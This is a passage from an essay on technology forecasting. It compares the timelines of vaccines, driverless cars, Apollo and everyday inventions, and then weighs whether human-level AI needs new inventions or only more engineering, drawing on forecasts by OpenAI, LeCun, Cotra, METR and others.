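Moderna saved much of this time by starting each trial before the previous one had finished. Companies rarely do this because they lose the money spent on the next trial if the earlier one fails. In 2020 governments took on much of that risk. The US government, for example, gave Moderna $472 million in July as its phase 3 trial began. It also paid companies to prepare for mass production before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. The Nation's *How Long Will It Take Until There's a Vaccine?* pointed out that this might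 waste billions of dollars but would save the months it takes to expand production.

The comparison slightly favours Moderna because the 11 months end with an emergency authorisation. Its vaccine received its full licence in January 2022, two years after the sequence was published.

Money also paid for many attempts at once. By October 2020, 30 vaccine candidates had reached phase 2 or 3 trials. MacPherson and colleagues found that, outside pandemic flu, only 3.2 per cent of candidates went from phase 2 to a licence within ten years. With 30 independent candidates at those odds, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.968³⁰, or 62 per cent. Most of the candidates targeted the same protein, so they were not independent, but a forecaster who considers only the average candidate's chance will still badly underestimate the chance that at least one succeeds.

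Widespread infection also shortened the vaccine trials, because a phase 3 trial cannot end until enough volunteers have caught the disease. Pfizer's final analysis used 170 cases from about 44,000 people, and 162 of those cases were in the placebo group. At a tenth of the infection rate, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long or ten times as many people.

None of this would have helped if an essential part had been missing. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. MacPherson and colleagues count 60 vaccine candidates against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, in 120 trials since 2005, and no regulator has licensed any of them. Researchers have had money, many parallel attempts and an urgent need for four decades, but HIV varies so much and hides so well that they still do not know how to produce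 reliable protection.

### The car that was nearly ready

Clarke thought the basic elements of a self-driving car already existed in his day. That was hard to dispute by 2007, when six driverless cars completed a 60-mile course through a mock town, among other traffic, in a contest run by the US Defense Department's research agency. Google began a project in 2009, and companies were soon promising dates for driverless cars.

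| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use one within five years | Google's successor company, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013: several self-driving models on sale by 2020 | None |
| Ford, 2016: a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford stopped funding the project in 2022 |
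| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

By early 2026 Waymo was selling several hundred thousand driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and the Chinese company Baidu ran a service of similar size, mostly in China. The capability Brin described exists, but the companies have had to introduce it city by city, in limited areas, and it is far from replacing human drivers.

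These promises are weaker evidence about forecasting than the vaccine surveys are. The people who made them were also trying to attract investors, customers and engineers, and they seldom said how sure they were. Still, many of the companies must have believed the work was nearly done, because they bet billions of dollars on dates like these.

Self-driving cars looked nearly finished because a car can drive well for a long time and still be much too dangerous. If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, a passenger could ride in it for months without seeing one. To get to one mistake every 10 million miles, the company would have to make the car a thousand times more reliable, which means doubling its reliability about ten times. At one doubling a year, that would take about ten years.

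Each round of improvement also tends to take longer, because engineers fix the common mistakes first and the cars then have to drive further before the rarer ones appear. Simulations are less help with situations that engineers have not thought of.

Proving that the car is safe takes longer still. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, worked out how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile is *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, it would cover *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, one needs this probability to be no higher than 5 per cent. That gives

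*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

or about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Measuring the actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, because it requires around 96 deaths.

Companies did not have to wait this long to compare their cars with human drivers, because injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths and can be compared after a few million miles. Waymo has made this comparison. By September 2025, 16 years after the project began, its cars had driven 127 million miles with no one at the wheel and, by the company's figures, with far fewer serious injuries than human drivers would have caused. That total would still have been too small for RAND's first test.

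A single rare event can also end a project. By October 2023, cars run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had driven about five million miles without a driver. That month, one of them hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

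### How reliable is reliable enough?

The same arithmetic applies to vaccines. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its main trial. If none of them had suffered a particular side effect, the true rate could still have been as high as 3/22,000, or about one in 7,000. The AstraZeneca vaccine later turned out to cause a dangerous clotting disorder in about one person in 50,000 to 100,000, which doctors discovered only after millions of people had received it. Regulators knew that trials could miss such effects, but they authorised the vaccines because the disease was killing thousands of people a day.

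The standard for Apollo was lower again. Three astronauts died in a fire on the ground in 1967, and one of the seven attempts at a landing failed and nearly killed its crew. A taxi company could not stay in business with that record, but NASA could call the project a triumph because it had promised to land people on the Moon and bring them home, and needed to do so only once.

The definition of a capability should therefore include how reliable it must be. A car that could drive itself across a city existed by about 2010, but one that could do so a million times without killing anyone took many more years. If a forecaster leaves reliability out, people may mistake the predicted date of a demonstration for the date of a service. The required reliability depends partly on the alternatives. A passenger can always take a taxi with a driver, but in December 2020 there was no older Covid vaccine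 to choose instead.

### Making the parts work together

NASA engineers developed a scale in the 1970s to describe how close a technology is to use. It now has nine *technology readiness levels*. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 3, a laboratory experiment has shown that the main idea works. At level 6, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use.

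The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, used the scale to examine whether programmes do better when they begin with mature parts. In a 1999 report, it found that development of the Comanche, an Army helicopter whose main new technologies were at levels 3 to 5 when the programme began, had gone 101 per cent over budget and 120 per cent over schedule. An anti-tank weapon that started with parts at levels 2 and 3 was 88 per cent over budget and 62 per cent behind schedule. In a 2006 review of major weapons, GAO found that development costs grew by about 5 per cent on average in programmes that started with mature technologies, and by about 35 per cent in the others.

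These figures support the idea that people can plan the work once the parts exist. They do not show how much of the difference comes from the parts themselves, because a programme that relies on untested technology is usually more ambitious in other ways too. An agency willing to start with immature parts may also budget optimistically.

By GAO's standard, Low's group was proposing to start early. The large F-1 engine was not due for its preliminary flight-rating tests until the end of 1963, and basic research on heating and radiation was continuing. "No breakthrough required" was a sound judgment about feasibility, but most of the parts would have scored in the middle of the technology readiness scale, so a large overrun was to be expected.

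Even if every part scores highly, the scores don't measure how well the parts work together. NASA had flown its earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules with pure oxygen inside, without a fire. The first Apollo capsule also used pure oxygen, and it contained a lot of wiring, nylon netting and other flammable material, and had a hatch that opened inwards. Engineers were familiar with each of these features separately. On 27 January 1967, during a test on the launch pad, a spark started a fire. The pressure inside held the hatch shut, and the three astronauts died within minutes. No American crew flew again until October 1968, and that delay alone ruled out a landing in 1967.

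Integration is hard to schedule because problems often appear only after people put the parts together. For a driverless car, integration includes dealing with other drivers, cyclists, police officers and roadworks, none of which the car's developer controls.

### Nobody paying, or nobody trying

Sometimes a technology is delayed because nobody will pay for it, as with the satellite that RAND designed in 1946. The Moon is an even clearer case. NASA's 1959 committee saw a landing as a step on the way to the planets, and ten years later engineers had every part they needed to keep going to the Moon. But nobody has landed there since December 1972, because after six successful landings the US government no longer wanted more of them enough to pay.

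Vaccine research gives a rough measure of how much lack of demand matters. MacPherson and colleagues looked at 67 candidates that had reached phase 2 but had not been licensed. Work on 20 of them stopped at about the time the outbreak ended, when there were fewer patients to study and fewer customers. Excluding those 20 raises the success rate for non-flu vaccines only from 3.2 per cent to 5 per cent. Lack of demand probably stopped some good vaccines, but most candidates seem to have failed for other reasons.

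People can easily mistake a poor product for a lack of demand. The essayist Gwern, in *Timing Technology*, recalls that the videophone appeared at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and then failed for decades. People explained that nobody wanted to put on make-up to answer a call. In 2012 he watched his aunt video chat with her daughter half a continent away, and concluded that the earlier videophones had not been good enough.

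A combination may also be delayed because nobody tries it. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, claimed somebody could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008. He said the obstacle was not technical and that "nobody was paying attention". Luckey started selling his headset to developers in 2012, so by his account the delay was about four years. He had an obvious reason to tell the story that way, but the price of his parts can be checked.

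The bicycle took much longer, and its case is more disputed. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a German baron, built a two-wheeled machine that the rider pushed along with his feet. French makers put pedals on the front wheel in the 1860s, and the modern form, with two wheels of similar size and a chain driving the back one, arrived in England in 1885. None of this depended on a new law of physics, and people had been making wheels for thousands of years.

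One explanation for the bicycle's late arrival is that parts were missing. A light, fast bicycle needs wheels with thin wire spokes under tension, steel tubes, good bearings and an accurate chain, which manufacturers could not supply until the second half of the nineteenth century. Air-filled tyres followed in 1888. Another explanation is that the design was hard to find. Jason Crawford, in *Why Did We Wait So Long for the Bicycle?* (2019), points out that earlier inventors of human-powered vehicles had mostly tried to build four-wheeled carriages. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Gwern quotes, thought that nobody could have designed the bicycle from theory and that it took thousands of odd models to find one that worked.

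Both explanations can be right, because they concern different capabilities. The bicycle of 1885 could not be built until its parts existed. But Drais's machine was mostly wood, and a good wheelwright could probably have built something like it centuries earlier. His predecessors seem to have lacked the knowledge that a person can stay upright on two wheels in line by steering into a fall. People learn this by trying to ride, and no list of parts would have included it. The Wrights, who made bicycles for a living, later had to discover something similar about aeroplanes.

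The wheeled suitcase looks like a clear example of a combination that nobody had thought of. Bernard Sadow, who worked for an American luggage company, had the idea at an airport in 1970, a year after the Moon landing. He put four small wheels on a suitcase and pulled it with a strap. Department stores turned it down until Macy's placed an order. In 1987 an airline pilot, Robert Plath, made the upright version with two wheels and a long handle that most travellers now use.

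Inventors had patented luggage with wheels before Sadow, and shops had sold wheels that travellers could strap to a case, but few people wanted them. Railway stations had porters and many steps, and few people walked long distances over smooth airport floors until mass air travel. The writer Katrine Marçal adds that sellers assumed a man would carry his own bags and his wife's, and would be ashamed to roll them. If this is right, the wheeled suitcase lacked customers rather than parts or an inventor. A forecaster in 1950 could have seen that it was possible but would have had no way to tell when men would be willing to use one.

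### Right about what, wrong about when

Gwern argues that forecasters are often surprisingly good at saying what will become possible and popular, but get the timing wrong by years or worse. His main evidence is Stewart Brand's book *The Media Lab*, about a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Brand visited in the 1980s. Its researchers described much of the digital life of the 1990s and 2000s, yet few of them became rich from it. People also expected smartphones for years while the actual phones were, in Gwern's words, "jokes", and then latecomers such as Apple and Google took the market.

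Gwern is mainly interested in people starting companies, who need the forecast date to be very accurate. They run out of money if they start too early and lose to a rival if they start too late, so an error of three years can be as bad as one of thirty. A government deciding whether to begin a project can tolerate a much larger error.

The table shows the expected and actual waits in the three cases, counted from the date of each forecast.

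| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornig panel, Moon landing | 14 years or more | 8.6 years | 0.6 or less |
| Low's group, Moon landing | 7 to 9 years | 8.4 years | about 1 |
| Fleming's study, Moon landing | 6 years | 8.1 years | 1.3 |
| Kane's experts, vaccine for those at highest risk | 9 months | 5½ months | 0.6 |
| Kane's experts, vaccine for the public | 15 months | 10 months | 0.7 |
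| Brin, driverless cars for ordinary people | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 |
| Musk, a million robotaxis | under 2 years | over 7 years so far | over 4 |

Gwern is right that people predicted the capability more reliably than the date. But apart from Musk's promise, the predicted dates were off by less than a factor of two, far closer than people could have come for atomic power in 1937. Most of Gwern's examples are enthusiasts whose dates were too early, but the vaccine experts and the Hornig panel, who had no product to sell, predicted dates that were too late.

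This is a small and favourable sample. All but the last of these forecasts concern something that eventually happened, so they leave out cases like the HIV vaccine, which people are still waiting for. Gwern's evidence has the same problem. He warns that people remember successful companies and forget the failures, but readers looking back at a 1980s book will also notice the predictions that came true more easily than those that never did. The claim that "ordinary people can use one" is also generous, since it refers to a taxi service that covers only part of one metropolitan area.

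Luckey's story fits Gwern's argument less well than Gwern suggests. Gwern thinks a good idea always attracts people who try it too early, until one of them happens to try it at the right time. If that were true, somebody should have built the cheap headset in 2008. Luckey says nobody was looking, perhaps because so many earlier attempts had failed.

Since nobody can know the right moment, Gwern recommends funding a varied set of projects and returning to old failures when a part that held them up has improved. Low's group did something like this when it kept two routes to the Moon open, and so did the US government when it backed several vaccines at once. Both could do this because they had enough money for some attempts to fail. A new company can usually afford only one attempt, so it needs a more accurate date than almost any in the table.

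## Does human-level AI need inventions or only engineering?

Davidson tried to estimate when human-level artificial intelligence (AI) would arrive. Nobody yet knows whether the parts needed to build it exist. Some researchers think present methods will be enough, given more computing power and engineering, while others think an essential idea is missing.

### The game of Go

A smaller dispute of this kind has been settled. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, told Wired that a program might beat the best human players in perhaps ten years, though he disliked making predictions. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) also reports that experts had expected it to take at least another decade. But in October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of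 the best players in the world, four games to one.

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. No computer can search them all, but a program can search fewer by considering only promising moves and by judging positions without playing them out to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo did both with neural networks, programs that learn from examples.

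One network learned from 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program. Silver and colleagues then improved a copy of it through self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself. A second network learned from such games to estimate who would win from a given position. Finally, a tree search explored possible continuations of the game, using one network to choose moves and the other to evaluate the resulting positions.

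None of these ideas was new. Tree search had already brought Go programs up to strong amateur level, other groups had trained networks to predict expert moves, and a backgammon program had learned by self-play in the early 1990s. A forecaster in 2014 could have listed all the parts but not predicted how they would behave together. When Silver and colleagues trained the second network on complete human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because positions from the same game are very similar. They had to generate 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play. They also found that the network that played better by itself guided the search less well, presumably because human players consider a wider range of good moves.

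AlphaGo fits the definition of engineering fairly well, because skilled people could expect to solve problems like these by trying things. But this is much easier to say in hindsight. Coulom had helped to invent the tree search, and even he expected a longer wait. The list of parts would also have been too long, because it would have included human games. In 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any and beat the program that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil.

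### More computing power

OpenAI has set a date for automating AI research. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. The later system would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal on time. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI set the goal and assessed its own success, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

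In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects more because he thinks progress in AI comes mainly from computing power. Researchers have also found new algorithms, but he sees these "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling", because progress on algorithms tends to come with access to bigger computers.

If researchers make more discoveries when they have more computing power for experiments, a forecaster can estimate how many to expect without knowing what they will be. Davidson made a similar assumption when he tied the yearly chance of success to computing power. Expecting discoveries at a predictable rate is different from saying that only engineering remains. It also differs from the argument about existing parts, which assumes that nobody can date a discovery.

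Pachocki's main example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI got its first encouraging results with this method in mid-2023 and released a model that used it in September 2024. Epoch AI later found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities had grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. A forecast that extended the older trend would have been too low, partly because of a method that hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about. The method did arrive along with bigger computers, as Pachocki's view implies. But companies whose ideas work also find it easier to raise money for computers, so we can't tell from this correlation which caused the other.

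The computer scientist Jeff Clune goes further. He says in Der Spiegel (2026) that solutions exist for every obstacle to self-improving AI and only need refining, and he compares the field to image generation a decade ago. That comparison also shows a difficulty, because few people in 2016 could have picked out the method that would become important. Many of the programs that later made realistic pictures used "diffusion", which researchers published in 2015 but did not get to work really well until 2020.

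### A part that may be missing

Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) and former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks large language models are a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). These models, which power chatbots, learn mostly by predicting the next word of a text. In October 2026, he argued that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026).

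LeCun also compares how much data children and language models learn from. In CafeF's account, *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI*, a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or up to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. The child has therefore seen about as much data as the model has read, and LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

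The arithmetic is fine, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and children born blind learn to reason without any visual data, although they do explore the world by touch. The comparison also counts only text, while many current models learn from images too. LeCun may still be right that something is missing, but we can't tell what it is from this calculation.

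LeCun expects a different approach to succeed, and his candidate is what he calls a world model, a program that predicts the consequences of actions. His company, AMI Labs, is building one that predicts a simplified description of what will happen next, without every detail.

LeCun and OpenAI disagree partly about which capability matters. A program could do AI research without being able to clear a table, and driverless taxis already carry passengers, though only in limited areas. Pachocki argues that AI needs to match only enough human abilities, not all of them, to be very useful or very dangerous. OpenAI could therefore meet its 2028 target even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence. They would still disagree about whether an automated researcher could find what AI is missing.

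Other researchers take a middle view and think the missing part is the ability to learn an unfamiliar job from a little experience. Companies now train models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and the models become much better at those tasks than at others. Pachocki agrees that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster. If AI systems can write their own practice tasks for each new subject, engineering may be enough to close the gap. But some work has no clear right answer, and if the systems can't produce useful practice for it, closing the gap may require a new idea, which could add ten years or more.

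### Can programs find the missing part?

Faster programming does not always make an idea arrive sooner. In the early 1960s the engineer Robert Gallager published a method for correcting errors in messages. In 1982 the computer scientist Judea Pearl independently devised much the same method for reasoning with probabilities, and in 1996 Radford Neal recognised that the two were the same. The computers of the 1960s could have run Pearl's method, so more computing power would not have helped. A program that read every paper and noticed that Gallager's method could be used to reason with probabilities might have saved twenty years.

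In November 2026 OpenAI published an update to its September report, also called *Research acceleration*. OpenAI estimated that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and much worse at writing the code that runs finished models (25 per cent). They still struggled with research judgment and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

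The update also covered where new ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are only a few people's recollections, and suggesting a change is much less than carrying out a research programme. Still, by these accounts Codex contributed to what may have been inventions, which nobody at OpenAI had reported for GPT-6 Astra.

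Automating part of the work speeds up the whole by less than one might expect. If agents do a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the overall speed rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

Doing half the work ten times faster makes the whole only 1.8 times faster. Even if the agents took no time at all, they would have to do half the work to double the pace.

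Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported something similar in September 2026. It rated Claude as having led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. But it found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. If that 26 per cent had taken no time, and AI had not helped with the rest, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times.

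OpenAI's figures are similar. Between May and October its researchers increased their use of agents about elevenfold. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that progress on the company's version of Epoch's index had averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. Most of the increase in agent use is recent, though, so any effect on new models may not have appeared yet.

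### Three ways to get a date

Forecasters' models of AI make different assumptions about what is missing. The Median Group, a small research group, assumes that AI needs more fundamental insights, which let programs do more with the same resources. Its model uses the record of past insights to estimate when enough will have accumulated. That date depends on how many insights remain, which we can't determine from a list of past ones. If researchers have two insights a year, they will need ten years to reach 20 more and 50 years to reach 100 more.

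In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead forecast when there would be enough computing power to train a human-level program. Her "biological anchors" are estimates of how much computation that would take, based on the brain and its history. The lowest is the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest covers all of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She then estimated when somebody could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her middle estimate was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

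Suppose the best programs need a million times more effective computing power to reach human level, or about 20 doublings. If the computing power that companies use doubles every year, and better algorithms double its effect every two and a half years, the total is 1.4 doublings a year and the wait is about 14 years. Cotra assumed roughly this rate for algorithms. Epoch AI later estimated that better algorithms double the effect of computing power about every eight months, which raises the total to 2.5 doublings a year and shortens the wait to eight years.

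By 2023 companies had passed the lowest of Cotra's anchors without producing human-level AI. This shows that reaching an estimate of the brain's computation is not enough by itself, but it does not refute her model, because she had given that anchor little weight.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody can predict when AI will arrive this way, because new methods keep changing how much computation a task needs. He thought these unpredictable methods would bring AI sooner than Cotra expected. An invention can speed up a technology's arrival by replacing a difficult route with an easier one, although people usually assume that a technology needing inventions must be further off.

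The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasts by extending measured trends. The main trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and tracks the length of task that a program can complete in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a person would need for the task. In 2026 AI Futures put the doubling time of this length at four to four and a half months. The group then adjusts for abilities that the tests miss, and for research speeding up as programs do more of it.

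In May 2026, METR estimated the task length at 16 hours or more for one of Anthropic's models, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven more doublings. These would take 28 months at four months per doubling, or 49 months at the seven-month rate that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

| Model | What it counts | Main assumption |
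|---|---|---|
| Median Group | Insights still to come | Past insights show how fast the rest will arrive |
| Biological anchors | Computing power still needed | Enough computation, with known kinds of method, will do |
| AI Futures | Doublings on measured tasks | Longer tasks need no new kind of ability, or research finds it on the way |

If human-level AI needs an idea as important as the one behind language models, and test scores do not help to predict such ideas, then extrapolating the scores is little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Most forecasters who extrapolate trends reject at least one of these premises. They point out that language models have repeatedly done things that experts said would need a new approach.

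### Secrets and neglected fields

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, about whether AI will advance steadily or in a sudden jump. Christiano argued that valuable technologies usually take a lot of work, and that the more valuable something is, the more people work on it. He concluded that a small idea should cause a big jump mainly in a neglected field. He thought few people worked on the aeroplane because the first ones were worth so little.

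Yudkowsky thought the Wright brothers knew an important fact that others had missed, and that such facts can go unnoticed in busy fields too. Adding researchers does not always uncover them, because a core team often gains little from growing beyond about fifty people.

Their colleague Rob Bensinger pointed out that the power of the first atomic bomb depended on physics, not on how gradually earlier explosives had improved. Rohin Shah, another colleague, replied that if sudden jumps are rare in many fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. He would start with about a 5 per cent chance of a jump and raise it only for a specific reason, such as evidence that the technology relies on entirely new physics. He saw no such reason for AI, because he did not think the brain was a different kind of thing from a neural network.

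The aeroplane supports each of them in part. The US War Department had given Samuel Langley $50,000 for his machine, while the Wrights spent about $1,000, so lack of money does not explain why others had not solved the problem of balance. But the Wrights' machine had little practical use for several years, as Christiano said.

Reasoning models are a more recent test, in a field with thousands of researchers and enormous budgets. By Pachocki's account, OpenAI saw that the method worked more than a year before it released a product, so even a crowded field can evidently contain secrets. This one gave OpenAI only a short lead, since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's.

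### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Yudkowsky and Christiano also made a prediction that people could check. They considered whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the standard by solving five of the six problems. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view about twice as much, as far as this one result goes. (Neither system solved the sixth problem, and Christiano had given only 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest one.)

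Larger groups did no better. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of the gold medal by 2025 at 8.6 per cent on average, and forecasters with excellent records put it at 2.3 per cent. Progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was also faster than the institute's newer expert panel expected. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its typical expert was substantially underestimating progress.

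People who run AI companies have made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic put Claude's share of its own code at just over 80 per cent. The company also said it expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027.

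In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* worked backwards from that date to the milestones AI would have to reach first. By March 2026, AI would have to succeed usually at engineering tasks that take a day, by June at tasks that take two weeks, and by September at tasks that take many months. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so they had not reached the March milestone. The comparison is rough because it involves another company and tasks that its researchers chose to hand over, but the gap between one day and many months is too large for these differences to explain.

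Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction a 6 per cent chance of coming true, and thought that this would probably require a breakthrough. It estimated that breakthroughs large enough to change the trend happen about once every ten years. At that rate, the chance of one in the 16 months before March 2027 was about 12 per cent, and it would also have had to be the right kind. But Redwood Research was too cautious about how quickly programs would progress on METR's tests. It expected them to reach the 16-hour mark at the end of 2026, and METR reported that result in May.

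Forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site, also moved later between 2025 and July 2026, even though AI systems' test scores rose during that time. In July 2026, its users' middle estimate for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was August 2028.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best program solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and then solved the one problem left that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguished the best programs.

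This is remarkable progress, but it is weak evidence about whether the remaining steps towards human-level AI need an invention. People had to write each problem, know its answer and put it in a form that a computer could check. The program did not have to decide which question was worth asking, or notice that a project was not making progress. Weeks later, OpenAI reported that its agents still failed at three-quarters of some kinds of programming work.

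Both sides would also have expected roughly this result. LeCun says that current AI does well at mathematics and programming because they are predictable, while most of the real world is not. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that engineering is enough and that an invention is still needed. If the chance of saturation was 95 per cent in the first case and 70 per cent in the second, seeing it should raise their probability that engineering is enough only from 50 to 58 per cent. Success at something LeCun says these models cannot do, such as controlling a robot in an unfamiliar house, would be much stronger evidence that engineering is enough. If models grew larger for years without getting better at research judgment, that would be much stronger evidence that an invention is needed.

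### When a solved task stops counting

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it, which researchers call the *AI effect*. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. By that definition, human-level AI can never arrive, and something will always seem to be missing.

Sometimes people have good reasons for changing their minds. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it could only play chess. People had discovered that winning at chess doesn't require general intelligence.

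LeCun now says that understanding language "turns out to be easy", but few people thought so before programs could do it. He may have learned something about language, or hindsight bias may be making him underrate a success because he knows how it was done. It's hard to tell which. AI companies have the opposite temptation, to overrate their successes, because a company that sets its own target can choose an easy one.

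Writing the definition down first helps with both problems, but definitions can go out of date. Metaculus requires a weakly general AI, among other things, to pass the kind of test used in the Loebner Prize, a discontinued annual contest for programs that imitate human conversation. The predicted date may therefore be moving later partly because forecasters doubt that anyone will run a suitable test.
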